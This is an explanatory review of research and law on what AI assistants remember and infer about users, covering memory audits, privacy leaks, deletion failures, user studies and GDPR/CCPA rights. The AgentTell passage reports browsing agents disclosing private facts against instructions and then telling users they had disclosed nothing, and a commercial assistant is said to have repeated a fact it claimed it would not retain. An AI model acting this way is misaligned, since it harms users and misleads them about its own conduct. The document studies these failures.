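An assistant might recommend films about Black families to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because it has inferred that the user is Black, or because the conversation was about Kwanzaa. Matched conversations can't distinguish between these explanations, because mentioning Kwanzaa changes both who the user appears to be and what the conversation is about.

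### Beliefs about the user, or just the topic?

Evidence from real conversations suggests that the topic of a conversation often affects the answers more than a belief about the user does. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took more than 34,000 conversations from people who had described themselves in surveys. They added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to each conversation, then compared three models' answers across demographic groups.

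Many differences were statistically significant but small. Average salary recommendations for the two most different groups were about $360 apart, while recommendations after individual conversations could differ by $20,000. Probes on two of the models detected people's characteristics only weakly. When a larger model, Kimi K2.6, was asked to name these characteristics, it did better than always choosing the most common answer on only two of the seven.

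The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the recommended salary much better. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work. In another comparison, Gemma's salary recommendations for two people from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average. The gap was only $14 larger when the two people came from different groups, but $184 larger when they had discussed different topics.

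This limits how much of the variation can come from who people really are, but a model's beliefs about them could still have an influence. For example, a model that assumed everyone interested in luxury travel was rich would also recommend higher salaries after conversations about it, and the surveys did not include income. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could leave the luxury travel conversation unchanged, steer only the model's belief about the user's income, and see whether the recommended salary changes. With current methods, steering that belief would probably change several others as well.

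## Can the user model be worked out from behaviour alone?

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which users, journalists and most regulators don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They can still vary what the assistant remembers or what they ask it, and compare the answers.

### With a memory and without it

The simplest test is to send the same request with and without a memory. Suppose Alice's assistant has stored "User has a chronic illness", and she wants to know whether this affects its travel advice. She would have to send the same travel request before and after removing that memory and anything else that mentions the illness, leaving the rest in place. Comparing ordinary chats with temporary ones, as described earlier, would test all her memories together.

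She would learn very little from one pair of answers, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the assistant recommends a spa hotel 60 per cent of the time with the memory and 30 per cent without it. The spa would then appear only in the answer with the memory in 42 per cent of pairs (0.6 × 0.7), only in the answer without it in 12 per cent, and in both or neither in 46 per cent. If the memory had no effect and the rate was always 30 per cent, the two answers would still differ in 42 per cent of pairs.

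With 50 runs of each kind, Alice should see about 30 spa hotels with the memory and 15 without it. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of four or five, so a gap of 15 is good evidence of influence. With only 10 runs of each, she should see about six and three, which is not much more than the gap of two that chance alone would typically produce. Each run should start in a new chat so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

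Adding almost any sentence to the context can change an answer, even with the randomness turned off. A good control is therefore to replace the memory with an irrelevant one, such as "User has a blue car".

Researchers also need to know how often a model would be right by guessing. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), four models with no memory answered 1,000 questions about users, and all scored below 3 per cent. When the models had memory, their correct answers therefore almost certainly came from it. A separate test compares answers with and without memory to see whether a model acts on a preference it can recall.

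The choice of request matters too. If Alice asks for "a nice hotel", an expensive suggestion may be sensible personalization. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers an agent that infers its user has a high income and suggests an expensive option, although the user wants the cheapest. If a memory about income raises the price of the suggestion when the user has asked for the cheapest option, the assistant has acted against the user's stated wish.

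### Changing one attribute

An auditor can also keep the memory and change one detail, such as the user's name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* did this with 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. The researchers measured how far each cue moved the answers from those given without a cue. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users signalled by the same type of cue, but at only 0.66 between users of the same race signalled by different types of cue.

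The form of the cue affected the answers more than the race it was meant to signal did. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference between Black and White users depended on the cue. An auditor who changes only a name can report the effect of that name, but needs to test other cues before attributing that effect to race.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical triage differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 36 comparisons with no real effect would produce about two false positives at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Switching the model between rating and ranking the applicants affected the results about as much as changing the names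 did.

A null result of this kind does not show that a model ignores race or gender. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) calls names a thin signal and notes that some models may pick it up better than others. Names also suggest social class, which a name swap cannot separate from race.

### ConMem: is the change useful?

Memory is meant to change some answers, so an auditor also has to decide which changes are welcome. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making that decision before a system stores a memory. In its example, a user planning a farewell dinner mentions that a co-worker doesn't eat meat, and the assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later the user asks for a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant filters out the beef.

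For each candidate memory, a language model writes three requests. The memory should help with the first and make no difference to the second. The third changes the person, the time or the situation, to test whether the assistant applies the memory too widely. The assistant answers each request with and without the memory. One judge model picks the better answer without being told which used the memory. Another is given the memory, checks whether it changed the answer, and labels any change useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky.

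ConMem converts the labels to points and averages them. For example, the memory "User is training for a marathon" might improve a meal plan (+1), have no effect on a spreadsheet (0), and lead the assistant to suggest long runs when the user asks for exercises for their elderly father (−1.5). The average is (1 + 0 − 1.5) / 3, or about −0.17. Because this is negative, ConMem would reject the memory. If the average is zero, ConMem uses another model to decide.

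The researchers tested ConMem on 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth storing or not. A language model wrote conversations to supply the missing background. ConMem agreed with the users on 75.2 per cent of the memories, but users wanted 72.2 per cent of them stored, so a system that stored everything would have scored almost as well. ConMem kept 89 per cent of the memories users wanted and rejected 39 per cent of those they didn't. An older method, MemoryBank, rejected 70 per cent of the unwanted memories but also about a third of the wanted ones.

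ConMem caught 59 per cent of outdated memories and 57 per cent of false ones, but only 38 per cent of those in which the assistant had inferred too much from what the user had said. It caught 13 per cent of the memories that users rejected because the assistant would apply them in the wrong context. Three test requests may be too few to reveal that problem.

ConMem's accuracy fell to 55 per cent when the researchers removed the judge that checks whether the memory caused the change, so knowing which answer is better is not enough to evaluate a memory. But ConMem generates only one answer per condition, with randomness at its lowest setting, so this judge has to rule out chance differences by reading the text.

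Judge models may also overrate personalization. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own requests, and some of the answers used their own memories. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and they liked aggressive personalization less. Judge models favoured the answers that used memory more often than the people did.

### MemoSync: did the agent use this memory?

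Developers face a similar problem with coding agents, which remember rules and preferences from earlier work. In interviews for *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 11 of 12 developers said they could not tell whether an agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. MemoSync lets developers choose the memories for each task and shows when the agent cites one. Afterwards, it labels each memory in one of four ways: it shaped the work, the agent violated it, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect.

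Suppose a project has a rule that code must record prices in whole cents. If the agent enters 12.5 instead of 1250 for a $12.50 order, MemoSync can report a violation even if the agent never mentioned the rule.

A separate branch of the agent's conversation reads the full exchange and produces the verdicts, but it does not repeat the task without the memory. A verdict of "shaped" is therefore weaker evidence of the memory's influence than a comparison of runs with and without the memory, because the agent might have used whole cents without it.

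In the main study, 132 people built two rental websites with a coding agent. A third used MemoSync, a third had automatic memory, and a third kept their rules in an editable text file. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the agent had applied each memory, and a language model rated how far the finished code reflected it. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.19 points with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file. MemoSync users also scored higher on the programming tasks, with 59.8 per cent of the maximum, compared with 47.7 per cent for automatic memory and 51.1 per cent for the text file.

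MemoSync users therefore understood more accurately what their memories did, although the gaps were small in every group. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the verdicts, because MemoSync also changed how people chose and edited memories. In a week-long trial with nine other developers, one went to write a paper while the agent worked and returned to find that MemoSync had flagged a memory the agent had ignored. The developer said they would have missed this with their previous tools.

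Such an audit is also easier when the assistant's output is code. Anyone can check whether a price is in cents, but a reader can't tell from a list of quiet hotels whether the assistant chose them because it believes Alice is ill.

### From one choice to a hypothesis

Li and colleagues study what an observer can learn without any control over the memory. The observer might be a colleague or a company that deals with a user's agent and sees only its replies and actions.

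Suppose the observer asks the agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent recommends vegetarian places and none that mainly serve meat. The agent may have inferred that its user is vegetarian. But the area might have many good vegetarian restaurants, or the model might recommend them to everyone.

Repeating the request shows whether the choice is stable, but the same local explanation could account for both answers. A different task is a better test. If the agent also picks vegetarian food when asked to arrange catering, the hypothesis becomes more likely, while a meat-heavy menu counts against it unless the request specified meat. An answer that doesn't involve choosing food is no evidence either way.

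Li and colleagues accept a claim only if at least one visible choice supports it and no comparable choice contradicts it. A claim based on a recommendation also needs support from a later answer. If two incompatible explanations still fit, they accept neither. They also do not infer claims about the user's health or ethics from "vegetarian".

A conclusion can match what the agent holds and still be false of the user, as it would be in the farewell dinner example.

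### Results on benchmarks and real services

Li and colleagues tested their method on 16,323 interactions from four benchmarks, each run with three memory systems. They scored the recovered claims with F1. For example, if a system holds four claims and an observer proposes five, three of which match, F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. They also measured how well the recovered claims predicted the agent's behaviour on new tasks, and compared the method with seven others.

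| Test | Li and colleagues' method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Claims recovered, benchmarks | 0.619 | 0.100 |
| Behaviour predicted on new tasks, benchmarks | 0.289 | 0.147 |
| Claims recovered, real services | 0.500 | 0.180 |

The first margin is less impressive than it looks, because most of the other methods were built to extract stored text or hidden instructions. Comparing versions of the method is more informative. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, the method scored 0.651 when earlier answers guided the choice of later tasks and 0.281 with a fixed series of tasks of about the same length. With only the first response, it scored close to zero.

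On that set, about 37 per cent of the accepted claims matched nothing in the reference list. Some may have been correct but worded differently, since the scoring compares words. Still, an auditor should treat a claim recovered this way as a lead to check.

The real services were Google's Memory Bank, Amazon's AgentCore and Mem0's hosted platform, which developers use to add memory to their own agents. The researchers gave each service histories of invented users and tested 20 memories it had definitely kept. The method scored highest on all three services with at most three requests, though its lead on Google's service could be due to chance.

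The researchers also tested OpenClaw, a complete personal agent. For all 25 memories tested, its first answer contained a choice that matched the stored preference, such as a scenic bike ride. But OpenClaw had kept only 28 of the 206 facts they checked, and they tested only facts it had kept. The results are therefore evidence of how exposed a retained memory is, but not much evidence of how much of what a user tells an agent will leak.

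### What an agent's choices tell outsiders

An auditor could use the same reasoning to check a provider's account of its memory. A shop or an employer could use it to learn about the person an agent represents without seeing that person's memory page.

In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse the web for their users. In one task, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union, then registers the user for a community event on another website. The user has told the agent not to share personal details with any website. The agent can complete the registration through one of several organizations, including the union, or without one. If it registers the user through the union, the organizers can infer the user's membership from that choice.

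Across 20 kinds of private fact, agents that had learned the fact revealed it in 61.1 per cent of sessions. The figure was 90.3 per cent for membership of organizations such as unions. The researchers rotated the facts and ran comparison sessions in which the agent had not learned the fact, to account for options it might have chosen anyway. Agents revealed the fact even in 56.7 per cent of the sessions in which they had written in their own notes that they must not share it. In 34.5 per cent of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. The user would need a record of the agent's choices to discover the leak.

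An agent can also reveal something about its user without disobeying an instruction. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of invented consumers. Some agents received a description of the consumer (for example, a consultant who travels often) but no budget, while others received only a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation with the seller's agent and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

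With the descriptions, each extra $100 that a consumer was meant to be willing to pay raised the estimate by about $100, compared with only $21 with the secret budgets. When references to the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions were removed from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $93, because the agent's questions and preferred features were enough to infer willingness to pay.

The buyers in the experiment were invented, and the researchers decided how much each would pay. The experiment shows that one language model can work out the spending level that another acted out, but not that a shop could use this to charge real customers more. It would be hard to prevent the leak by telling the agent to keep the spending level secret, because the agent was shopping as its user had asked.

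### Hiding the choices costs personalization

Li and colleagues tried three defences. One checks whether each reply is appropriate to disclose, and another checks how the recipient could use it. After 16 follow-up requests, an observer could still recover about 65 per cent as much with the first of these as with no defence, and about 90 per cent as much with the second. The observer can combine several replies that may each look harmless.

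In the third defence, the agent compares each choice with the one it would make without personalization, and withholds choices once they have revealed too much. This cut the average recovery score to 0.187, but often made the agent less useful. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the agent's task score was 0.48 with this defence and 0.66 and 0.68 with the other two. On a tool-use benchmark, it did much better than the first defence, so how much usefulness is lost depends on the task. No setting stopped recovery entirely while keeping the agent's full performance.

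Choosing a vegetarian restaurant helps a vegetarian user because it fits their diet, and that fit also lets an observer infer the diet. Being useful doesn't always require revealing such information, though. In the trade union example, the agent could have registered the user just as well without naming an organization.

### Checking a provider's account

To check a provider's claims about deletion, an auditor could create two test accounts with identical histories, except that one mentions an illness. The auditor would delete everything about the illness from that account, then repeat the same varied tasks on both accounts many times. If the assistant's choices still differed consistently between the accounts, something about the illness would have survived, whatever the memory page showed. The test could also catch information that the assistant does not mention when asked.

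If the assistant behaved the same way across the accounts, the provider's claim would be more credible, but the system might still hold the information. It may store a memory that it never retrieves, or an inference that affects only certain requests. If an inference about illness changes the answer to one request in 100, an auditor who tries 50 randomly chosen requests will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, even if every change is obvious.

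Even when the assistant's choice depends on something about the user, behaviour alone may not show whether the assistant read it in a stored entry, found it in an old chat or inferred it while answering.

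## What do users want to see, and do their corrections work?

Suppose Alice finds that her assistant has stored "User has a chronic illness". She may want to correct the entry, hide it or leave it alone, and her choice may depend on more than whether it is true. Whether her correction works depends on where else the assistant can find the same information.

### Reactions to 215 inferences

The eighteen ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were aged 18 to 54. Half were women, and fifteen used a language model every day. The researchers' software, called the Reflective Layer, read up to 100 recent conversations per person and up to four messages from each conversation. From an average of 208 messages per person, it extracted 554 facts and generated 411 inferences.

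Participants could browse the inferences on a graph that linked each one to the messages behind it, on a dashboard sorted by category, or in a list with the most sensitive first. They picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The software then added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category, so nearly everyone rated twelve inferences. The ratings therefore describe reactions to striking or sensitive inferences better than reactions to typical ones.

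The 18 participants were more interested than upset, averaging 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset" on five-point scales. Their comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Wrong inferences bothered people far more often than correct ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate, and with 22 of the roughly 34 they rated inaccurate. In one case, the software had recorded a single request as a lasting habit. In another, it listed acting as an interest of someone who had only been brainstorming for a course.

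People also rejected some accurate inferences, seeing little value in the system knowing 23 of the 166. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions. Another agreed with a conclusion about her planning habits but could not see why the system would need it. Others worried about exposing information such as their gender identity or unpublished research.

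People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences also surprised them. Comfort averaged 3.17 for the 12 inferences that people found intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for the 23 that were both. When an inference surprised people, they wanted to know how the system could have worked it out. Showing them the source messages might therefore reduce their discomfort, but the study did not compare versions with and without those messages.

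### Correction, restriction and expiry

Participants wanted different controls for different problems. They wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, and one wished she could simply reply, "chat, you're wrong". Some were happy for the system to keep true but private inferences if they could restrict who used them. Participants also wanted information tied to a single task to expire when the task ended.

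Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI platform using an inference to improve later conversations (3.75 out of 5). They were much less comfortable with advertisers using it to choose advertisements (2.58) or other companies' tools using it to act for them (2.34). Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the scores cannot show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. Comfort with the platform using an inference also varied by subject, averaging 4.17 for interests and 3.11 for relationships.

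All the participants had agreed to let research software process their chat histories. People who object more strongly to being profiled probably didn't take part, so these scores may overstate how comfortable ChatGPT users are in general.

### What people think memory is

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China aged 19 to 27 for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up stored text and adds it to the model's context. The interviews centred on ChatGPT's memory, although some participants had never used it.

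The users had different ideas of how memory worked. Some thought it lasted only as long as one conversation, while others thought their chats became training data for the model. Several described a system that summarizes conversations and selects points to keep, which is closest to what ChatGPT does. Many, including an AI researcher, said they didn't know. Such misunderstandings could affect what people disclose. Someone who thinks closing a chat erases it has less reason to hold back or to look for a delete button.

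The interviewees complained that they could not control what the system saved. One said that ChatGPT announces a new memory but "won't tell you which memory was used". ChatGPT's Sources feature now partly addresses that complaint. Inferences troubled people because they had never supplied the information themselves, and one compared this to "running naked". Others wanted the system to show what it had inferred and how confident it was, and to let them delete the inferences. One interviewee doubted that deleting a memory in the app removed it from the company's database.

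### How a deleted inference returns

A user can try to correct an assistant by editing the stored text, deleting the chats behind it, or telling the assistant not to mention the subject. TalkTuner let users make a different kind of correction on an open model, by changing what the model has inferred about them directly in its activations. The memory controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work on text instead.

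Editing the stored text doesn't remove the chats that support the inference. In the earlier example, waking at four and wanting one-handed recipes suggested that a user had a baby. Suppose those two cues come from separate chats, and the user deletes the stored entry "User has a baby". If the system later retrieves both chats, the probability that the user has a baby is still 84 per cent. Deleting only the recipe chat lowers it to 40 per cent. Deleting both chats returns it to 10 per cent, the share of parents among all users.

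The assistant's replies can also preserve a deleted fact. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who says they live in Paris and then asks for advice. The model tailors its advice to Paris, so its replies still reveal the location after the user deletes the messages that state it. Giving the model only the last five messages doesn't solve the problem, because the location can pass from one reply to the next.

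Ohrimenko showed similar failures in three commercial assistants, with one example for each. During the exchange, ChatGPT mentioned a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Copilot said it would not retain a fact that the user had removed from its saved memories, but then mentioned it again because it was still in the chat. Gemini's replies still included the user's location after the user had deleted the messages that mentioned it.

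To remove such traces, Ohrimenko built DeLLM, which records the messages the model was given for each reply. Suppose replies 2, 4 and 8 used message 1, while reply 6 used only message 5. If the user deletes message 1, DeLLM also deletes replies 2, 4 and 8 but keeps reply 6.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with 100 invented users, each of whom had told the model ten facts about themselves. Deletion reduced DeLLM's accuracy on questions about the deleted facts from 100 to 2.5 per cent. When gpt-5-nano, using ordinary memory, was asked to remove the facts, it still answered 98.5 per cent of the questions correctly. In a test with longer facts about fictional authors, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on the facts it was asked to forget rose from 89 to 95 per cent, possibly because each request repeated the fact closer to the question.

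DeLLM does not track connections between a user's own messages. If someone deletes "I live in Paris" but has also mentioned running beside the Seine, the second message remains, and a model can infer the city again from it. A model could likewise infer the baby again from the user's other messages.

### Asking an assistant to forget

A larger experiment tested whether memory systems act on requests made in conversation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, created 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation had a second version in which small talk replaced the requests. The researchers compared the two versions to avoid crediting a system with forgetting something it had never stored.

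To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information, even when asked five kinds of trick question. It also had to remember unrelated facts and, in most cases, be able to learn a similar new fact. The best system passed on 2 of the 135 requests, and most systems passed on none. Thirteen requests concerned inferences, such as how long a user had lived at their address, which follows from the address and the moving date. A system could keep the underlying facts and still pass if it stopped stating the inference.

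This test is demanding, but many systems also failed on direct questions alone. Mem0 with GPT-5.6-Luna handled 8.5 per cent of these questions correctly. The best result was 53.6 per cent, from a version of DeepSeek that read the whole transcript each time. But that version often denied having information that nobody had asked it to forget.

Many requests never changed the store. One system saved the request as another message. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them. LangMem can delete notes, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it deleted too much, including a street address that no request had mentioned.

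Replacing a fact worked better. When a user said they now preferred Italian restaurants to Thai ones, for example, the system only had to use the new preference. With the two stronger language models, every system answered at least 61.9 per cent of such questions correctly. But the systems usually revealed the old information when asked trick questions. Someone who wants better restaurant suggestions may not mind, but Alice would if she were trying to remove a false entry about her health.

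The researchers deliberately did not use the systems' delete functions, so a user who deletes entries by hand might get better results, though copies can still survive. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Such systems also write new memories from old ones, so a detail can spread beyond the entry a user finds. Version 2.2.1 of Mem0 also copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. That copy is a privacy problem, but it affects answers only if the assistant retrieves it.

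### Deletion in commercial assistants

Jarin and colleagues also measured how much deletion helped with each of the five assistants they tested. Using free accounts, they gave the assistants the invented details in ordinary conversation. They then deleted the chats and memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about every detail.

The table shows how often four of the assistants gave the right detail when asked directly.

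| Assistant | Chats deleted, memories kept | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Replika still gave the right detail 13.4 per cent of the time after both deletions. The differences between products are less certain than they look, because when the details instead came from pasted text containing words such as "remember", the rate after deletion was only 1.9 per cent for Copilot and 7.9 per cent for Gemini.

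Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since ChatGPT's disclosures included relationship status, which has few possible values. Ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT also disclosed, would have been much harder to guess. The 48-hour wait was also too short to distinguish a slow deletion from a failed one, because OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some deletions.

This experiment measured what assistants disclosed after users deleted everything. No published experiment appears to have corrected a single inference in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and measured whether the assistant's everyday advice changed. If Alice deletes the entry about her illness, nobody yet knows how likely that is to change which hotels the assistant suggests.

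Researchers also know little about whether corrections last. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of what agents' memories reveal after deletion did not test whether the deleted information reappears over time. A system could draw the same inference again from new chats a month later.

### Changing what the model believes

An assistant can stop mentioning a fact but still retain it. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, studied this distinction in Google's Gemma 3. When the model writes a reply, it uses activations from earlier in the conversation. Ramesh recorded which activations belonged to each exchange, so that software could exclude those of a given exchange on request.

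In one example, a user describes three bicycles, later reports buying a fourth, and then asks the model to forget the purchase but keep the rest, including a tourist office's phone number. The model disclosed deleted answers less often when the software excluded an exchange's activations than when the model was told to forget. In a small test, however, an attack could still detect that the model had once stored some of the deleted records. Later parts of the conversation could still carry the deleted exchange's influence because the model had computed them after reading it. Removing that influence would require running the model again on the conversation without the exchange.

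A new chat avoids those traces because the model computes new activations from the text it receives. But the model can make the same inference again if that text still contains the evidence for it.

Users can also correct a belief by telling the model the truth, but the correction may not last. Neplenbroek and colleagues tracked what three models retained when users introduced themselves and then discussed neutral topics for six turns. At the end, the stated age group was still the most probable about 90 per cent of the time, but for Gemma the stated gender was still the most probable only 69 per cent of the time.

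When users discussed topics stereotypically associated with another group, the models sometimes inferred that group instead of the identity the users had stated. For example, after white users discussed such topics, the probe on Gemma indicated the stereotyped group more often than white. Steering usually restored the stated identity, but it mostly failed to stop the models from guessing an identity when users had not given one.

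### The costs of showing inferences

Seeing an inference can be distressing even when it is accurate. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, one woman saw an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and demanding coursework. She said it was "bringing back memories of those struggles" and that she had not expected to see it. Most participants reported little distress, and one compared the tool to a journal. But participants could skip items and had a researcher with them, unlike someone who opens a settings page alone. A provider could reduce the risk by showing sensitive categories only when the user chooses to open them.

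A readout can also give people false confidence that they know what the assistant has inferred about them. When the Reflective Layer suggested that a participant might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." But the inference came from the researchers' software, and ChatGPT may never have made it. Labelling each item as stored text, an inference or a researcher's estimate would help, as would showing the evidence for it. Participants used the evidence to tell whether the software had misunderstood a message or made something up.

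Correcting a false readout can give away information. If a page wrongly lists a user as Catholic and the user changes this to Muslim, the system gains a sensitive fact that it may not have had. The user should be able to reject the entry without supplying the right answer.

Checking inferences also takes effort. The Reflective Layer generated an average of 411 inferences per participant from only part of each person's history. Reading them at ten seconds each would take nearly 70 minutes. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Zhang and colleagues propose that users approve each memory before the system saves it, but warn that more control can lead to mental overload and "privacy fatigue".

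Reviewing inferences would take users less time if the assistant ranked them by sensitivity, or asked only when a new inference contradicted an old one. Providers could also restrict certain subjects by default. Relationships would be an obvious choice, but users' preferences varied so much within each category that a blanket rule would block inferences some of them welcome. Automatic expiry would protect even users who never open the page, but it would sometimes delete things they wanted the assistant to remember.

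## What can the law make a provider disclose?

Providers chose to build the memory pages and delete buttons described so far, but data protection law gives users rights that do not depend on those features. In the European Union and California, Alice can formally ask a company what it holds about her, and the answer has to include many of its inferences. The law is much less clear about an inference that exists only in a model's activations.

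### When an inference counts as personal data

The GDPR gives people the right to obtain a copy of their personal data (Article 15) and to have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says that access lets people check that data about them is accurate and that the organization is processing it lawfully, making it easier to have the data corrected or erased (EDPB, 2025).

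Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has twice ruled on whether that includes an organization's own conclusions about someone, both times under the law that preceded the GDPR.

In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal documents in which officials had assessed their cases. The CJEU held that details such as an applicant's religion and ethnicity were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not in itself personal data. The Court reasoned that applicants could check the details and have them corrected, but could not do this with the analysis. A provider might argue that an assistant's inferences are also analysis.

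The CJEU's 2017 judgment in *Nowak* (Case C-434/16) makes that argument hard to sustain. Nowak, a trainee accountant, wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. The information only has to be linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect. "User has a chronic illness" is linked to Alice by its content, because it is about her health, and by its purpose, because the assistant keeps it to tailor answers to her. It is therefore personal data even if nobody can show that it ever changed an answer.

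A 2022 draft of the EDPB's guidelines was similarly broad. It extended access to data that an organization observes about someone or derives from other data, according to Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests*. Custers and Vrabec write in *Tell me something new* that most GDPR rights apply to data obtained directly or indirectly from the person, but that how these rights should work in practice is often unclear.

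### When an inference is inaccurate

*Nowak* also limits the right to correction. Whether data is accurate depends on why the organization collected it. Exam answers are collected to show what candidates knew at the time, so candidates can't use this right to fix wrong answers afterward.

An assistant stores inferences to describe its user, so a false inference looks inaccurate in the legal sense. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026), of the law firm ZwillGen, describe a system that wrongly drops a user's gluten allergy after the user asks for a bakery for a friend. They treat this as an accuracy problem under both EU and Californian law.

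A provider could reply that an entry such as "User may have a chronic illness (70 per cent)" correctly records the system's estimate, just as a harsh comment correctly records an examiner's opinion. One of the Court's examples of inaccuracy in *Nowak* is a comment that misrecords the examiner's evaluation, which is a failure of faithfulness. Alice would have to argue that the purpose of the entry is to describe her, not to document the system's reasoning. That seems the better reading for a personal assistant, but *Nowak* does not settle the question.

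### Data that indirectly reveals something sensitive

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the CJEU considered how far those categories extend. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner.

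A spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information is special category data. According to Out-Law's *data attributes revealing sensitive personal data can be ‘special category’ data*, this includes facts that someone could reach by comparison or deduction.

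The request for a hotel refrigerator to store medical supplies is a clue of this kind. If the ruling applies to every such clue, a large part of an ordinary chat history could be special category data. But the deduction in the Lithuanian case took one step and was nearly certain, while an assistant may combine several weak clues to reach a conclusion about someone's health. It is debatable how far the ruling covers the separate messages containing those clues, but it much more clearly covers a stored sentence that states the conclusion.

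The rules on special categories of data restrict what a provider may keep and use. Alice would still rely on Article 15 to see that data, because these rules give her no additional right to see it.

### Explaining an automated decision

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain sociodemographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court hearing the case, the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal had classed her as not creditworthy. An assistant's memory page could likewise show the user one profile while the system uses another.

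In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, and the method's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. For a credit profile like hers, it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to comparing an assistant's answers with and without a memory. She could obtain the profile itself through the ordinary right of access.

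The right to this explanation applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan because an assistant had inferred a low income would almost certainly qualify, while a list of hotels normally would not. The GDPR requires the explanation "at least in those cases", so users could argue that the right also covers other decisions, but the judgment does not establish this.

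### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities, among other things. In response to a state legislator's question, the California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concluded that people can also demand the inferences a company has generated itself.

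A business must disclose an inference only if the inference meets two conditions. The business must have drawn it from the kinds of information listed in the statute, a broad list that includes online activity, purchases and employment. The business must also use it to create a profile, meaning to predict something significant about the person. In the opinion's example, a company works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to make a delivery and then deletes it. The company doesn't have to disclose the code, because it didn't use the code to identify the customer or predict anything about them.

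The request for the opinion included the objection that companies generate inferences internally and do not collect them from consumers. The Attorney General replied that the right to know covers information collected "about" consumers, not just from them. This distinction could prevent someone from having an inference deleted, because the opinion describes the right to delete as covering information that a business collects from consumers. A right to request corrections took effect in 2023.

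Trade secrecy gives a provider only a limited defence against disclosure. The Attorney General distinguishes a company's algorithm, which may be a trade secret, from the algorithm's conclusions about a person, which the company must normally disclose. A company that withholds an inference as a trade secret must explain why and ultimately prove that it is one. In the EU, a provider that cites trade secrecy to avoid explaining an automated decision must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

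The opinion carries weight but does not bind the courts. Consumers can sue under the statute only over certain data breaches, so if a company refused Alice's request, she would have to rely on the Attorney General or the state's privacy agency to act.

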